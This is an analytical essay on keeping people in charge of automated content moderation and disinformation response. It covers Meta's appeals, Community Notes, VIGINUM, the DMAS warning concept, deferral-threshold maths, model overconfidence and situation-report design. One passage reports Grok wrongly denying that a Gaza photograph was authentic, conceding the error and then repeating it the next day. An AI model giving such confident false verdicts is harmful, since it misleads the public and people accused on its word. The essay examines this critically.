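In the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. Software removed the post under the rule on graphic violence, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier was highly confident that the post broke the rule. No person reviewed either decision. The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta re-examined the post and could not tell whether the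 video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited. Meta also concluded that even if the video did show them, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness of the violence. Meta restored the video and added a copy to a matching bank, a store of known videos, so that software would keep identical copies up with the same warning.

People were involved from the start in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* case, which concerned a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October. Meta's rules prohibited footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even when shared to condemn the attack, so the company put a copy of the video in a matching bank. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted the video with a caption urging people to understand the horror, and software correctly applied the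 policy and removed it.

By then, families were sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow the videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its cross-check list, whose posts are guaranteed extra human review. On 16 November it extended the exception to new posts from all accounts, and it announced the change on 5 December. Meta said it staggered the start partly because it was unsure how much human review it could provide.

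The Board overturned both removals. It found that deleting the hostage video had followed Meta's policy at the time, but that Meta had taken too long to change the policy. It blamed the Al-Shifa removal on insufficient human oversight of automated moderation and said the lower thresholds might have made matters worse. That is uncertain, because the classifier rejected the appeal with high confidence and could well have removed the post under the old threshold too. Meta removed the hostage video through matching, which does not depend on the lowered thresholds. The two cases show how mistakes got past Meta's process, but not how many extra mistakes the lower thresholds caused.

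Letting software alone reject an appeal would also be hard to reconcile with the DSA, which already applied to Instagram in the EU. The Board instead judged the case by Meta's policies and human-rights commitments.

Meta had still not restored the old thresholds on 11 December 2023. After the Board's decisions, Meta said it would take no further action on the Al-Shifa post, according to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*. Meta also said there would be no more updates because the Board had made no recommendations. The Board later asked Meta to explain how it sets the thresholds for ignoring, reviewing or removing a post, and Meta marked that request as complete in its report on the second half of 2024.

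Meta has since changed direction twice. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and said it would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over more enforcement during the next few years, but that people would keep the most consequential decisions (Meta, 2026). According to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, its examples of these decisions were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. They did not include appeals over a single deleted video, like the one from Al-Shifa.

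By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company was aiming for more than 90% in some formats by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta had trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct the next model with.

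In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new AI moderation systems were deleting legitimate posts and handling nuance badly, especially outside English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, also quotes the company's reply that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average covers a great deal of spam and nudity and could improve while decisions about war footage in Arabic got worse. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 657 account takedowns in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The group can count only the cases it hears about, and its figures do not show whether a takedown was a mistake or whether software or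 a person was responsible.

### Notes that machines write and people rate

Through its Community Notes programme, X (formerly Twitter) lets volunteers attach short corrections to misleading posts. Since July 2025, outside developers have also been able to connect AI programs that write notes. Only people may rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only after enough raters find it helpful.

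A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. The published algorithm instead looks for agreement between people who normally disagree. It scores each rating from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful) and fits this model:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's general generosity and i_n is the helpfulness of the note. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. In the basic version of the rule, X shows a note once i_n reaches 0.40.

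Suppose the allied navy's supporters all rate a note on the ferry video as helpful, and the navy's critics all rate it as unhelpful. The viewpoint terms account for that split, so i_n stays low however many supporters vote. It rises only when some critics also find the note helpful. The algorithm makes a high i_n even harder to reach by penalising a large i_n more heavily than large viewpoint terms.

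The notes seem to work when they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that posts received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes after a note was attached. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most of the spread happened before the note was attached. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that X had published fewer than one in ten of the notes written since 2021. AI writers can draft more notes, but the shortage is of ratings from people who disagree with each other, and more drafts might leave each note with fewer of those ratings.

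The rule also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the ferry footage were authentic but both camps believed it was fake, a note wrongly calling it fake could pass.

### Fact-checks with no reviewer

Users on the same platform can get an answer much faster by tagging Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, which replies in public without anyone approving the text. In August 2025, Grok identified a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as a 2018 picture of a Yemeni child. The news agency AFP reported that its photographer had taken the picture in Gaza City that month and that the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, had posted the photograph, and people accused him of spreading disinformation because of Grok's answer. When users challenged it, Grok acknowledged the mistake, but it gave the same wrong answer again the next day.

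This was a commission error made without a human officer involved. A Community Note making the same claim would have needed support from people on both sides of a bitter dispute, and some of them might have looked up the photographer. They might also have taken a day to agree, or never agreed. One documented mistake does not show how often Grok is wrong. Many of its answers are presumably correct and arrive before a human would have started. But a government that ran a similar chatbot under its own name would be issuing mistaken denials like this one as official statements, including some about real victims.

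### How France moves from detection to accusation

The French government has separated the people who investigate a campaign from those who respond to it. A July 2021 decree created VIGINUM, the government's unit for detecting foreign digital interference. The unit belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, so the AI Act's national-security exclusion probably covers software built only for VIGINUM's work.

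VIGINUM's analysts study publicly accessible posts and websites. To classify a case as foreign digital interference, they look for the involvement of a foreign actor, plainly false or misleading claims, large-scale artificial or automated distribution, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. They pass their findings to the General Secretariat, which coordinates with the foreign, interior and armed forces ministries. Their officials consider whether to keep monitoring the case, alert a platform or go public. VIGINUM can publish the technical evidence, but naming a foreign state as responsible is a political decision.

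France used this procedure in June 2023 against a campaign that had copied the websites of newspapers and of the French foreign ministry. VIGINUM set out the evidence in a report, and the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, condemned the operation in her own name and attributed it to Russian actors. Critics could therefore test the evidence in the report, and parliament could question the minister about her decision to make the accusation.

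The arrangement is slow because several ministries may have to agree before anyone makes a public statement. A plain correction can be published faster. Since September 2025 the foreign ministry has run an X account, French Response, to answer false claims about France. If a French version of the ferry video appeared, a diplomat could post the ship's position the same evening, once the navy had agreed to release it. The minister would wait for VIGINUM's report before accusing anyone of making the forgery.

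## At which steps should a person decide, and when should the machine ask?

France puts people at nearly every step, from the analyst who classifies a case to the minister who makes the accusation. A government that gave most of this work to software would have to choose which steps to leave to people. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger (2025) of the German Aerospace Center propose an answer, a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System (DMAS) that would warn NATO governments about a campaign before it took full effect. They call the DMAS a theoretical concept, and nobody has built it.

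### A warning system with a person in the middle

The DMAS would work in six steps:

1. Detectors and web crawlers tag suspicious articles, videos and posts on chosen topics, such as an election or a conflict. At this stage the software ignores whether anyone meant to deceive.
2. The software collects background data on the tagged items, including who posted them, when and from where.
3. A pattern-recognition program compares the items with a pattern defined in advance, which combines topics, timing, accounts and possible links to hostile governments. A human operator can point the program at a neglected region or subject, which restarts the search.
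4. The operator decides whether the match is a real campaign.
5. If she decides that it is not, the system sends no alert and goes on monitoring.
6. If she decides that it is, the system sends the alert automatically, and authorities outside the DMAS choose what to do about it.

In the ferry case, the software would tag the clip, collect the posting times and find that the cluster of accounts fits the pattern. If the operator confirmed a campaign, officials would receive a warning, but the public would see nothing. The ministry's duty officer would still need to approve the rebuttal, at a decision point outside the DMAS.

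Kosack and Krüger leave the first two steps to software because people could not read so much material in time. They think these steps can run unsupervised without risk to the system's security or reliability. That seems too optimistic. They also suggest forwarding tagged items to platforms so that moderators can delete them early. Since the software tags items before anyone has checked for intent or coordination, moderators could delete a passenger's authentic footage before the operator saw the case. In a paper for the same NATO symposium, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) rate detection itself as high risk, because a false positive labels an innocent person as an offender, and biased software may make that mistake more often with minorities.

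### Can a person recognise a decoy?

Kosack and Krüger argue for human control mainly on security grounds, whereas most arguments for it concern responsibility or law. They think a detector that no one checks is easy to defeat.

A decoy attack is a fake campaign built to set off the detector and so exhaust or discredit it. It only has to show enough of the features in the detector's pattern, such as new accounts, a suspicious location and rapid reposting, and doesn't have to persuade anybody. Kosack and Krüger expect decoys to be cheaper than real campaigns, partly because generative AI can write the content and partly because some of these features rarely change, so a method that works once may keep working. If forty false alerts reach a ministry in one week, its officials may ignore the next alert, the real one about the ferry.

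The attacker would have to find out by trial and error what sets off an alert, so he needs to know which attempts succeeded. He learns little if the alert stays inside the government. But if the ministry automatically rebuts whatever its detector flags, he can tell from each rebuttal that his last attempt worked.

Kosack and Krüger rely on the operator to judge plausibility. A real campaign has to convince people, so its makers should take care over details that decoy makers neglect. The paper reports no test of whether operators can tell the difference, and they may not be able to. EEAS found that much of the AI-generated material in real campaigns is also crude, so it might fail a plausibility test. The tools that make decoys easy to produce can also make them look better. An operator who sees a dozen badly captioned copies of the ferry clip cannot tell from the captions whether they are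 a careless attempt to deceive dockworkers or decoys meant to waste her time.

The operator may not need to know the copies' purpose to choose a response. If nobody is watching them, the ministry should probably leave them alone. If dockworkers are sharing them, the copies do harm even if they began as a decoy. Reach and likely effect are easier to judge than intent, and the operator may have information that the software lacks, such as plans for a strike at the port. Intent matters more if the ministry wants to accuse someone or suspects that somebody is attacking its detector. A run of similar false alarms is better evidence of such an attack than the quality of any single clip.

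Putting an operator at step four also gives the attacker a new target. The operator keeps decoys from reaching the officials who receive alerts, but each decoy takes some of her time. After rejecting thirty clumsy clusters, she may reject the next without much thought, so an attacker could make the opening posts of a real campaign clumsy to get them rejected too.

The other weakness is a regional blind spot. Designers will sensibly tune a DMAS to the languages, places and actors involved in earlier campaigns, and the software will then be worse at noticing campaigns from elsewhere. Kosack and Krüger want the operator to watch the neglected areas and redirect the search, but the software has already collected and tagged most of what she sees. They would recruit experts on known adversaries and brief them daily, but such experts may share the priorities that produced the blind spot. Kosack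 and Krüger also assume that software cannot take in new information every day, which is less true of language models that can search the web.

A more dependable check would be to show the operator some items that the software did not flag. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that when software selects the posts for review, it gets no corrections on the rest because people never see them. Their algorithm therefore reserves some reviewing time for posts chosen mainly because a human verdict would help train the model. At most one of these posts waits in the queue at a time, so that they don't displace urgent cases. This helps with posts that the software collected but misjudged, though someone outside the system still has to notice any channels that it never collected.

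### What it costs to ask

No ministry can put every tagged item in front of a person, so the software needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that a campaign is real. The expected costs of the three choices are:

- **Ignore it:** pL, where L is the loss if a real campaign goes unanswered.
- **Respond at once:** (1 − p)F, where F is the cost of responding to a false alarm.
- **Ask a person:** c + pD + (1 − p)mF, where c is the cost of the review, D is the loss from delay if the campaign is real, and m is the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves.

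These formulas assume that the reviewer never rejects a real campaign, and that an immediate response to one prevents all the harm and causes none. The second assumption is optimistic, given the EEAS warning about publicising obscure fakes.

The software should ask when p is between (c + mF) / (L − D + mF) and ((1 − m)F − c) / ((1 − m)F + D). Below that range, ignoring has a lower expected loss than asking, and above it, responding at once has a lower expected loss than asking.

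Suppose, for illustration, that L = 50, F = 100, c = 1 and D = 10. If the reviewer catches every false alarm (m = 0), asking has the lowest expected loss for any p between 0.025 and 0.90. If she approves half of them (m = 0.5), that range narrows to about 0.57 to 0.82.

| Probability that the campaign is real | Ignore | Respond at once | Ask, m = 0 | Ask, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 98 | 1.2 | 50.2 |
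| 0.30 | 15 | 70 | 4 | 39 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 40 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 42.5 | 15 | 9.5 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 13 |

The benefit of asking falls faster than the width of the band suggests. At p = 0.60, the perfect reviewer reduces the expected cost from 30 to 7, while the one who approves half the false alarms reduces it only to 27. At p = 0.30, consulting the second reviewer is worse than ignoring the case, because she would let through too many mistaken rebuttals. Once m exceeds 0.77, there is no value of p at which asking is the cheapest choice. A reviewer who approves the machine's errors removes much of the reason to ask her, although the ministry still pays for her time and for the delay. (Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how large m can be.)

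If a reviewer rejected a fifth of real campaigns but made no other mistakes, the band would narrow to about 0.03 to 0.84.

Doctors have used a similar rule for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower probability, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test only in between. In an automated response, the reviewer takes the place of the test. A laboratory can measure a blood test's error rate, but a ministry is unlikely to know m for its duty officers, and m may change over a single shift.

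Lykouris and Weng object to the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use to pick posts for human review. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. With a fixed threshold, when a crisis brings more borderline posts, every post waits longer for review. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from trusting the machine exceeds the estimated loss from lengthening the queue. In the ferry example, a longer queue increases D. If the review lasted until the story was over, D would equal L and asking would always be worse than doing nothing.

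Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see the true harm of every post, which in effect sets m to zero. Their results therefore apply to rationing the time of good reviewers, and following them may lead to too much review if reviewers often approve mistakes.

### Why the machine's confidence is not enough

The rule needs a value for p, and the obvious source is the machine's own confidence. An organisation can set a deferral threshold and send cases to a person when the machine's confidence falls below it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the cases the machine decides but sends more cases to people. The threshold works only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong.

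Suppose the software assigns a 97% probability that a cluster of Swahili posts about the ferry is a real campaign, but only 60% of such clusters are. If a mistaken response counts as a loss of 100, the software calculates an expected loss of 3 from responding at once, but the true figure is 40. Asking a perfect reviewer would have meant a loss of 7. The software does not ask, because it uses the faulty probability to decide whether to ask.

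How often this happens depends on the model and the task. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found a more useful signal in a set of biographical claims, where confidence averaged 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for false ones. But only five claims were false, and one of them scored at least 0.90.

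Some recent models rarely make confident mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Over 10,000 cases, that would be 30 confident mistakes for Claude and 510 for DeepSeek. If a ministry switched to a cheaper model without resetting the confidence threshold above which answers skip human review, it could get many more unreviewed errors.

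The problem is worse in languages other than English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in English and 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language, by 3.5 percentage points on average, and in most cases its confidence fell by less than its accuracy. On texts that people had translated into Swahili, accuracy fell by 8.8 points. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4o, which gave wrong answers in confident wording 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English.

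Fact-checking shows the same weakness. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested eight models on 1,500 claims in eight languages. The models misjudged 15.7% of the translated claims that they had judged correctly in English. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions with Agent and Retrieval* (2025), three models working without documents correctly judged 75% to 92% of claims from the Global North, but only 55% to 78% of those from the Global South. When the researchers supplied the right document, accuracy was at least 97% for both groups. This suggests that an operator who finds a reliable local source may help the machine more than one who only approves or rejects its conclusion.

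None of these experiments involved influence campaigns, so a ministry cannot use their figures to set its threshold. But the results make the regional blind spots in the DMAS more worrying, because users may get little warning of them from the software's confidence.

Decoys are a further difficulty for deferral thresholds. A good decoy contains the features that the detector looks for, so it should produce high confidence and pass without review. Kosack and Krüger avoid this by having the operator decide every match, whatever confidence the software reports. If an organisation later added a confidence threshold to save her time, she would no longer see the most convincing decoys, which are the cases where they most wanted her to decide.

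### Asking because of the stakes, or because the case is new

The system can also decide whether to ask based on the consequences of the proposed response, which the formula represents as F. With the other numbers unchanged and a perfect reviewer, a label that a platform can easily remove might have F = 10, and the software should stop asking once p reaches 0.45. For an accusation against a government, with F = 1,000, it should ask until p reaches 0.99. If a mistake is no worse than having to do the review, there is no point in asking.

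van Diggelen and colleagues offer a starting point for ranking responses. After workshops with ten experts in Adelaide in 2024, they classed bans, takedowns and retaliatory campaigns as high risk. They classed slowing the spread of a post, offering an alternative narrative and teaching users about manipulation as medium risk, and they recommend relying on medium-risk measures. They describe the ranking as their initial ideas. It mostly considers harm to users, so a ministry's rebuttal of the ferry video would count as medium risk even though a mistaken one could badly damage the ministry's credibility.

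A trigger based on consequence is hard for an attacker to evade, because he cannot make an accusation less serious by writing his posts differently. Its weakness is that software can mislabel thousands of posts without human review, because each label is too minor to trigger one.

Novelty is a third reason to ask. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates it from ambiguity. A case is ambiguous if the available features don't settle the answer, as when the accounts sharing the ferry clip look partly like a bot network and partly like passengers. A case is novel if it differs too much from the training data, as when a detector trained on public posts is applied to a campaign of forwarded voice messages. The detector may be wrong about a novel case even when its confidence is high. A separate filter can check for novelty before the detector runs,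 so the check does not depend on the detector's confidence.

The filter can also miss decoys, which may not look new because they copy a familiar pattern. After an unexpected event, such as the death of a head of state, nearly everything looks new, so the filter would send reviewers many more cases when they were already busy.

These triggers miss different cases, so an organisation has good reason to combine them. Consequence should come first. Any public statement in a government's name should go to a person, whatever the software's confidence. For the ferry video, that rule alone would send the rebuttal to the duty officer. Confidence and novelty can then determine which smaller, reversible steps she also needs to see.

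### An escalation score from cyber defence

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) combines several triggers in a design for protecting computer networks. The training method rewards one program, the Blue Team, for stopping attacks, and a second, the Red Team, for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. Both must follow a map of permitted steps, so neither can go from a first alert to blocking a threat without collecting evidence.

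The system then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1. Clarity measures how focused and stable the reasons for an action are. Completeness depends partly on how many similar cases the system has encountered, so it includes a measure of novelty. Confidence depends partly on whether the two programs agree. The system may act alone if the score is high, gathers more evidence if it is middling, and asks a person if it is low. It also sends the case to a person if the programs strongly disagree, whatever the score.

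The middle band would suit the ferry video. If the software's result is uncertain because it lacks the ship's position, it should get that from the navy before interrupting the duty officer, who could only guess without it.

Adding the three parts together is riskier. With equal weights, a case that scores 0.90 for clarity, 0.30 for completeness and 0.95 for confidence gets a combined score of about 0.72. If the threshold were 0.70, the system would act alone on a kind of case it has hardly ever encountered. A separate minimum for each part would prevent high confidence from making up for unfamiliarity.

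Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on a public dataset of network attacks, their system treated 1.8% of harmless cases as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. Without the Red Team, the rate rose to 21.2%. The data came from a laboratory, and no human reviewers took part, so the results do not measure m. The researchers also concede that two programs with the same blind spots may agree on a wrong answer. For influence operations, two language models that learned from similar web text could misread the same Swahili caption, and the case would not go to a person because the models agreed.

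The order of the steps also matters. According to the text, strong disagreement suspends execution, but in the published procedure the system "simulate[s] or execute[s]" an action before it calculates the score. An influence-response system that followed this order could post a rebuttal before asking the duty officer about it.

### When nobody answers in time

A decision point also needs a rule for what happens when the person doesn't respond. Annett and Giordano propose a command model with mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. It requires deeper human involvement when the risk is high and allows more autonomy when time is short. They do not say which should take priority in a case like the ferry video, which is both risky and urgent.

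In practice, the officer is in the loop only if the system holds the rebuttal when she has not answered by the deadline. If the time-out default is to proceed, she is only on the loop, even if the ministry's policy requires a person to approve every public statement.

The deferral rule also helps with this choice. At the deadline, the options are still to ignore the campaign or respond to it, but the delay has already lost 10 of the 50 that a response could have saved. Responding now has the lower expected loss only if p is above F / (F + L − D), which is 0.71 in the example, up from 0.67 before the delay. A missed deadline makes a late rebuttal slightly harder to justify, even though it may feel more urgent. For the removable label, with F = 10, the system could proceed if p is above 0.20. For the accusation, with F = 1,000, p would have to be above 0.96. Given how often some models are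 confidently wrong, a government should not let software make accusations by default.

Attackers can exploit either default for when reviewers don't respond in time. They can flood reviewers with decoys so that a false accusation goes out unread if the system proceeds, or a true correction is held back if it waits. A ministry has to decide which failure would do less harm, and the answer will differ between a label and an accusation.

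Zhang and colleagues suggest a "fatigue budget", a limit on how many cases each analyst receives in a given period. Serious cases reach the analyst immediately, and the rest wait for a later batch. They also describe how engineers could verify that the system eventually escalates every highly uncertain case. Neither measure covers what happens if the analyst does not reply.

On platforms, even waiting for a reviewer favours one side. In the model that Lykouris and Weng use, the software keeps or removes each post when it arrives, and that decision stands until a reviewer gets to it. If the software wrongly removed a fact-checker's post, the post would stay down until then.

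Silence can also hurt people outside government. After a stabbing attack at a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024, accounts on X falsely named a student, Ben Cohen, as the killer. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that he faced abuse for roughly 14 hours and that a television news channel repeated the claim. His name appeared in 72,000 posts, many of them from people trying to correct the error. If an authority had held its correction until the morning shift, it would have left him to deal with this alone.

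A ministry can often avoid choosing between a full rebuttal and silence by preparing a less risky statement. Its officials could approve one in advance saying that they are checking the ship's records and have not confirmed the video. As long as they really are checking, the statement is true whether or not the warship fired, so F is low. If the video was already spreading widely at the deadline, the system could release that statement and pass the rebuttal to the officer's deputy.

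## What should a situation report show so that a person can judge it quickly?

When the ferry case reaches the duty officer, nearly everything she knows about it comes from a one-page situation report on a screen. A situation report is a short, structured account of what is happening, how the writer knows it, how sure the writer is and what the reader can do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies had rules for such reports long before software began to draft them, and most of those rules still make sense. But people can approve a report too quickly when it is quick to read, so it also has to make mistakes easy to notice.

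### Fixed fields and the conclusion first

The form in Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]*, from an unofficial website for American soldiers, opens with seven identifying lines, which cover the date and time, the reporting unit, any earlier report, the originator, the unit described, and that unit's home and present locations. The U.S. Marine Corps says it uses fixed fields in its own report formats because they put information in a logical order, keep the data complete and allow short codes that save transmission time. Fixed fields also make gaps easier to see. If nobody has filled in the ferry report's line for the ship's position, the officer will see the blank, but she could easily miss the same omission in a fluent paragraph.

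Seven lines of identification suit a headquarters that collates fifty reports a day better than they suit an officer with forty minutes. Under the US Army's rules for ordinary correspondence, the writer instead puts the recommendation or conclusion in the first or second paragraph, an approach soldiers call "bottom line up front". The reader should understand the whole text in a single rapid reading.

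In Harvard Gazette's *Tips on how to connect with people who dont have time to* (2023), the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers says that busy readers jump around a text, so headings help them. He also warns that the more requests a message contains, the less likely readers are to act on any one of them. If a ferry report includes requests to approve a rebuttal, notify two allies and rate the quality of the analysis, the officer may give the rebuttal less attention.

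The conclusion-first rule has a drawback when a machine writes the report. The officer reads "forged" before any evidence, and she may then read the evidence looking for confirmation. Hiding the conclusion would slow her down on every case. As a compromise, the report could open with the decision she has to make and the main judgement, followed directly by the weakest point in the evidence.

### Likelihood and confidence

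The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to choose from a fixed set of terms when they state how likely something is.

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
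| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The terms prevent a common misunderstanding, in which an analyst writes "probably" to mean 60% and the reader takes it to mean 90%. But they are too coarse to settle the ferry case by themselves. With the illustrative costs used earlier for the deferral rule, an immediate rebuttal was better than silence once the probability of a real campaign passed 0.67. "Likely" covers probabilities above and below that threshold, so the report should print the system's number beside the word if the number is reliable.

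Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the basis for that judgement, such as the quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts are not allowed to put the two in the same sentence because such sentences had confused senior readers, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff. The paper is based on information up to April 2019. The 2007 version of the directive had told analysts to state their confidence but had not defined the levels, so agencies invented their own criteria.

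Separating the sentences did not end the confusion, because the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. Thin evidence should lower the analyst's confidence and also move the likelihood estimate away from certainty. The university's example of a nonsensical pair is a forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, followed by a statement of low confidence. It also found that most products seemed to default to "moderate", so the label gives the reader little information. ODNI has since revised the standards, most recently in June 2023 according to its *IC Analytic Standards*, but the directive still does not define high, moderate or low confidence.

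The reason for a confidence level is more useful to the duty officer than the level itself, because it can show her what to check. If the report says its confidence is moderate because the claim rests on the allied navy's own log, which nobody else has confirmed, she can phone someone who might confirm it.

### Evidence, assumptions and advocacy

ODNI also requires analysts to keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgements. In the ferry case, the evidence includes the fact that 46 accounts posted the clip within nine minutes. The claim that one organisation controls them is a judgement. The accuracy of the ship's log is an assumption, and because the case depends on it, the report should explain what follows if the log is wrong.

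Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their minds. The most plausible alternative here may be that the clip is genuine footage of an old naval exercise with a new caption. The allied ship would still be innocent, but a ministry that had called the clip AI-generated would be wrong. Reports issued regularly, such as daily crisis reports, should note any change in the judgements since the last version. That would help the officer's deputy, who takes over after forty minutes.

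The directive forbids analysts to shape an assessment to favour a particular policy, and American intelligence agencies generally leave policy to others. That rule is hard to apply to a system that both assesses the ferry video and recommends the rebuttal. The system may describe the threat in terms that make its own recommendation look necessary, even if nobody designed it to. Putting the assessment and the recommendation under separate headings won't prevent this, but it lets the officer accept one and refuse the other.

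The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the tradecraft standards for placing relevance to the decision-maker fifth of nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. The criticism has some merit for a report with a deadline, because an accurate history of the accounts behind the ferry clip is of little use to an officer who still does not know whether the navy will let her publish the ship's position.

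### What a DISARM code can and cannot show

An analyst who finds nearly identical captions on dozens of posts can record them under the DISARM code for copied text, T0084.001. The officer reading the report then doesn't have to guess what "inauthentic activity" means. An ally can use the code to search its own files for the same technique without translating the analyst's prose. Across many incidents, codes may also show that one group of accounts keeps combining the same methods, which can support an attribution.

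A code records a method, and people with different aims use the same methods. Dockworkers who paste a union's text into their posts produce nearly identical captions, as an influence operation might. The code does not show whether they mean to deceive anyone, who organised them, whether the claim is true or how many people believed it.

Some codes also contain a conclusion. T0087.001, for example, stands for an AI-generated video. If the software assigns it because an image classifier gave the clip a high score, the officer may read the code as independent evidence that the clip is fake, when it is based only on that score. The report should put each code next to the observation behind it and leave out codes that presuppose the disputed fact.

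### Making the machine's reasoning visible

None of these standards was designed for a report whose author is also a machine with a plan. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory addressed that problem in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and applies them to the machine itself:

1. What the agent is doing: its goal, its current state and its plan.
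2. Why it is doing it: the reasoning, and the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the projected result, the chance of failure and the uncertainty in the projection.

For the ferry system, the first level would be the plan to publish a rebuttal tonight. The second would be the reasons for the plan, here the ship's logged position and the cluster of accounts. The third would be a forecast of how far the clip will spread with and without the rebuttal. The forecast is the hardest to supply because few governments have good data on what their rebuttals achieve.

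Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its projections. In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because it did not reflect outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants made better choices when the display showed more, and their workload and response time did not rise.

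This is encouraging for the ferry case, where the agent might also lack a fact that the officer knows, such as a planned strike at the port. If she can see which facts the agent used, she can notice that one is missing. But the agent in the experiment failed in three missions out of eight, so people had a constant reason to check its reasoning. The experiment does not show whether they would read it as closely after a month of correct recommendations.

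More transparency can also make people less careful. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the agent gave its reasons, but they became more complacent again when the display also showed how old the agent's information was. The researchers thought the extra detail was ambiguous because participants could not easily tell what an older report implied for the route. For the same reason, "log entry 190 minutes old" may confuse the duty officer unless the report adds that the entry covers the time of the alleged attack.

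### Drones that explained themselves

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied explanations under time pressure in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). They recorded simulated search missions in which drones changed their behaviour and an explanation appeared on the operator's screen. A drone might fly lower because it had detected mist, or start to track a person it had found. Some of the explanations were wrong. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one clip of about 90 seconds and answered questions about it, and seven people with drone experience watched all five clips.

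In a study of drone notices, short explanations worked better than detailed ones. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the crowd workers who saw brief notices understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed boxes with operational data. One participant managed to read the details for only one of the drones. A ferry report that lists every account's creation date could also be harder to understand.

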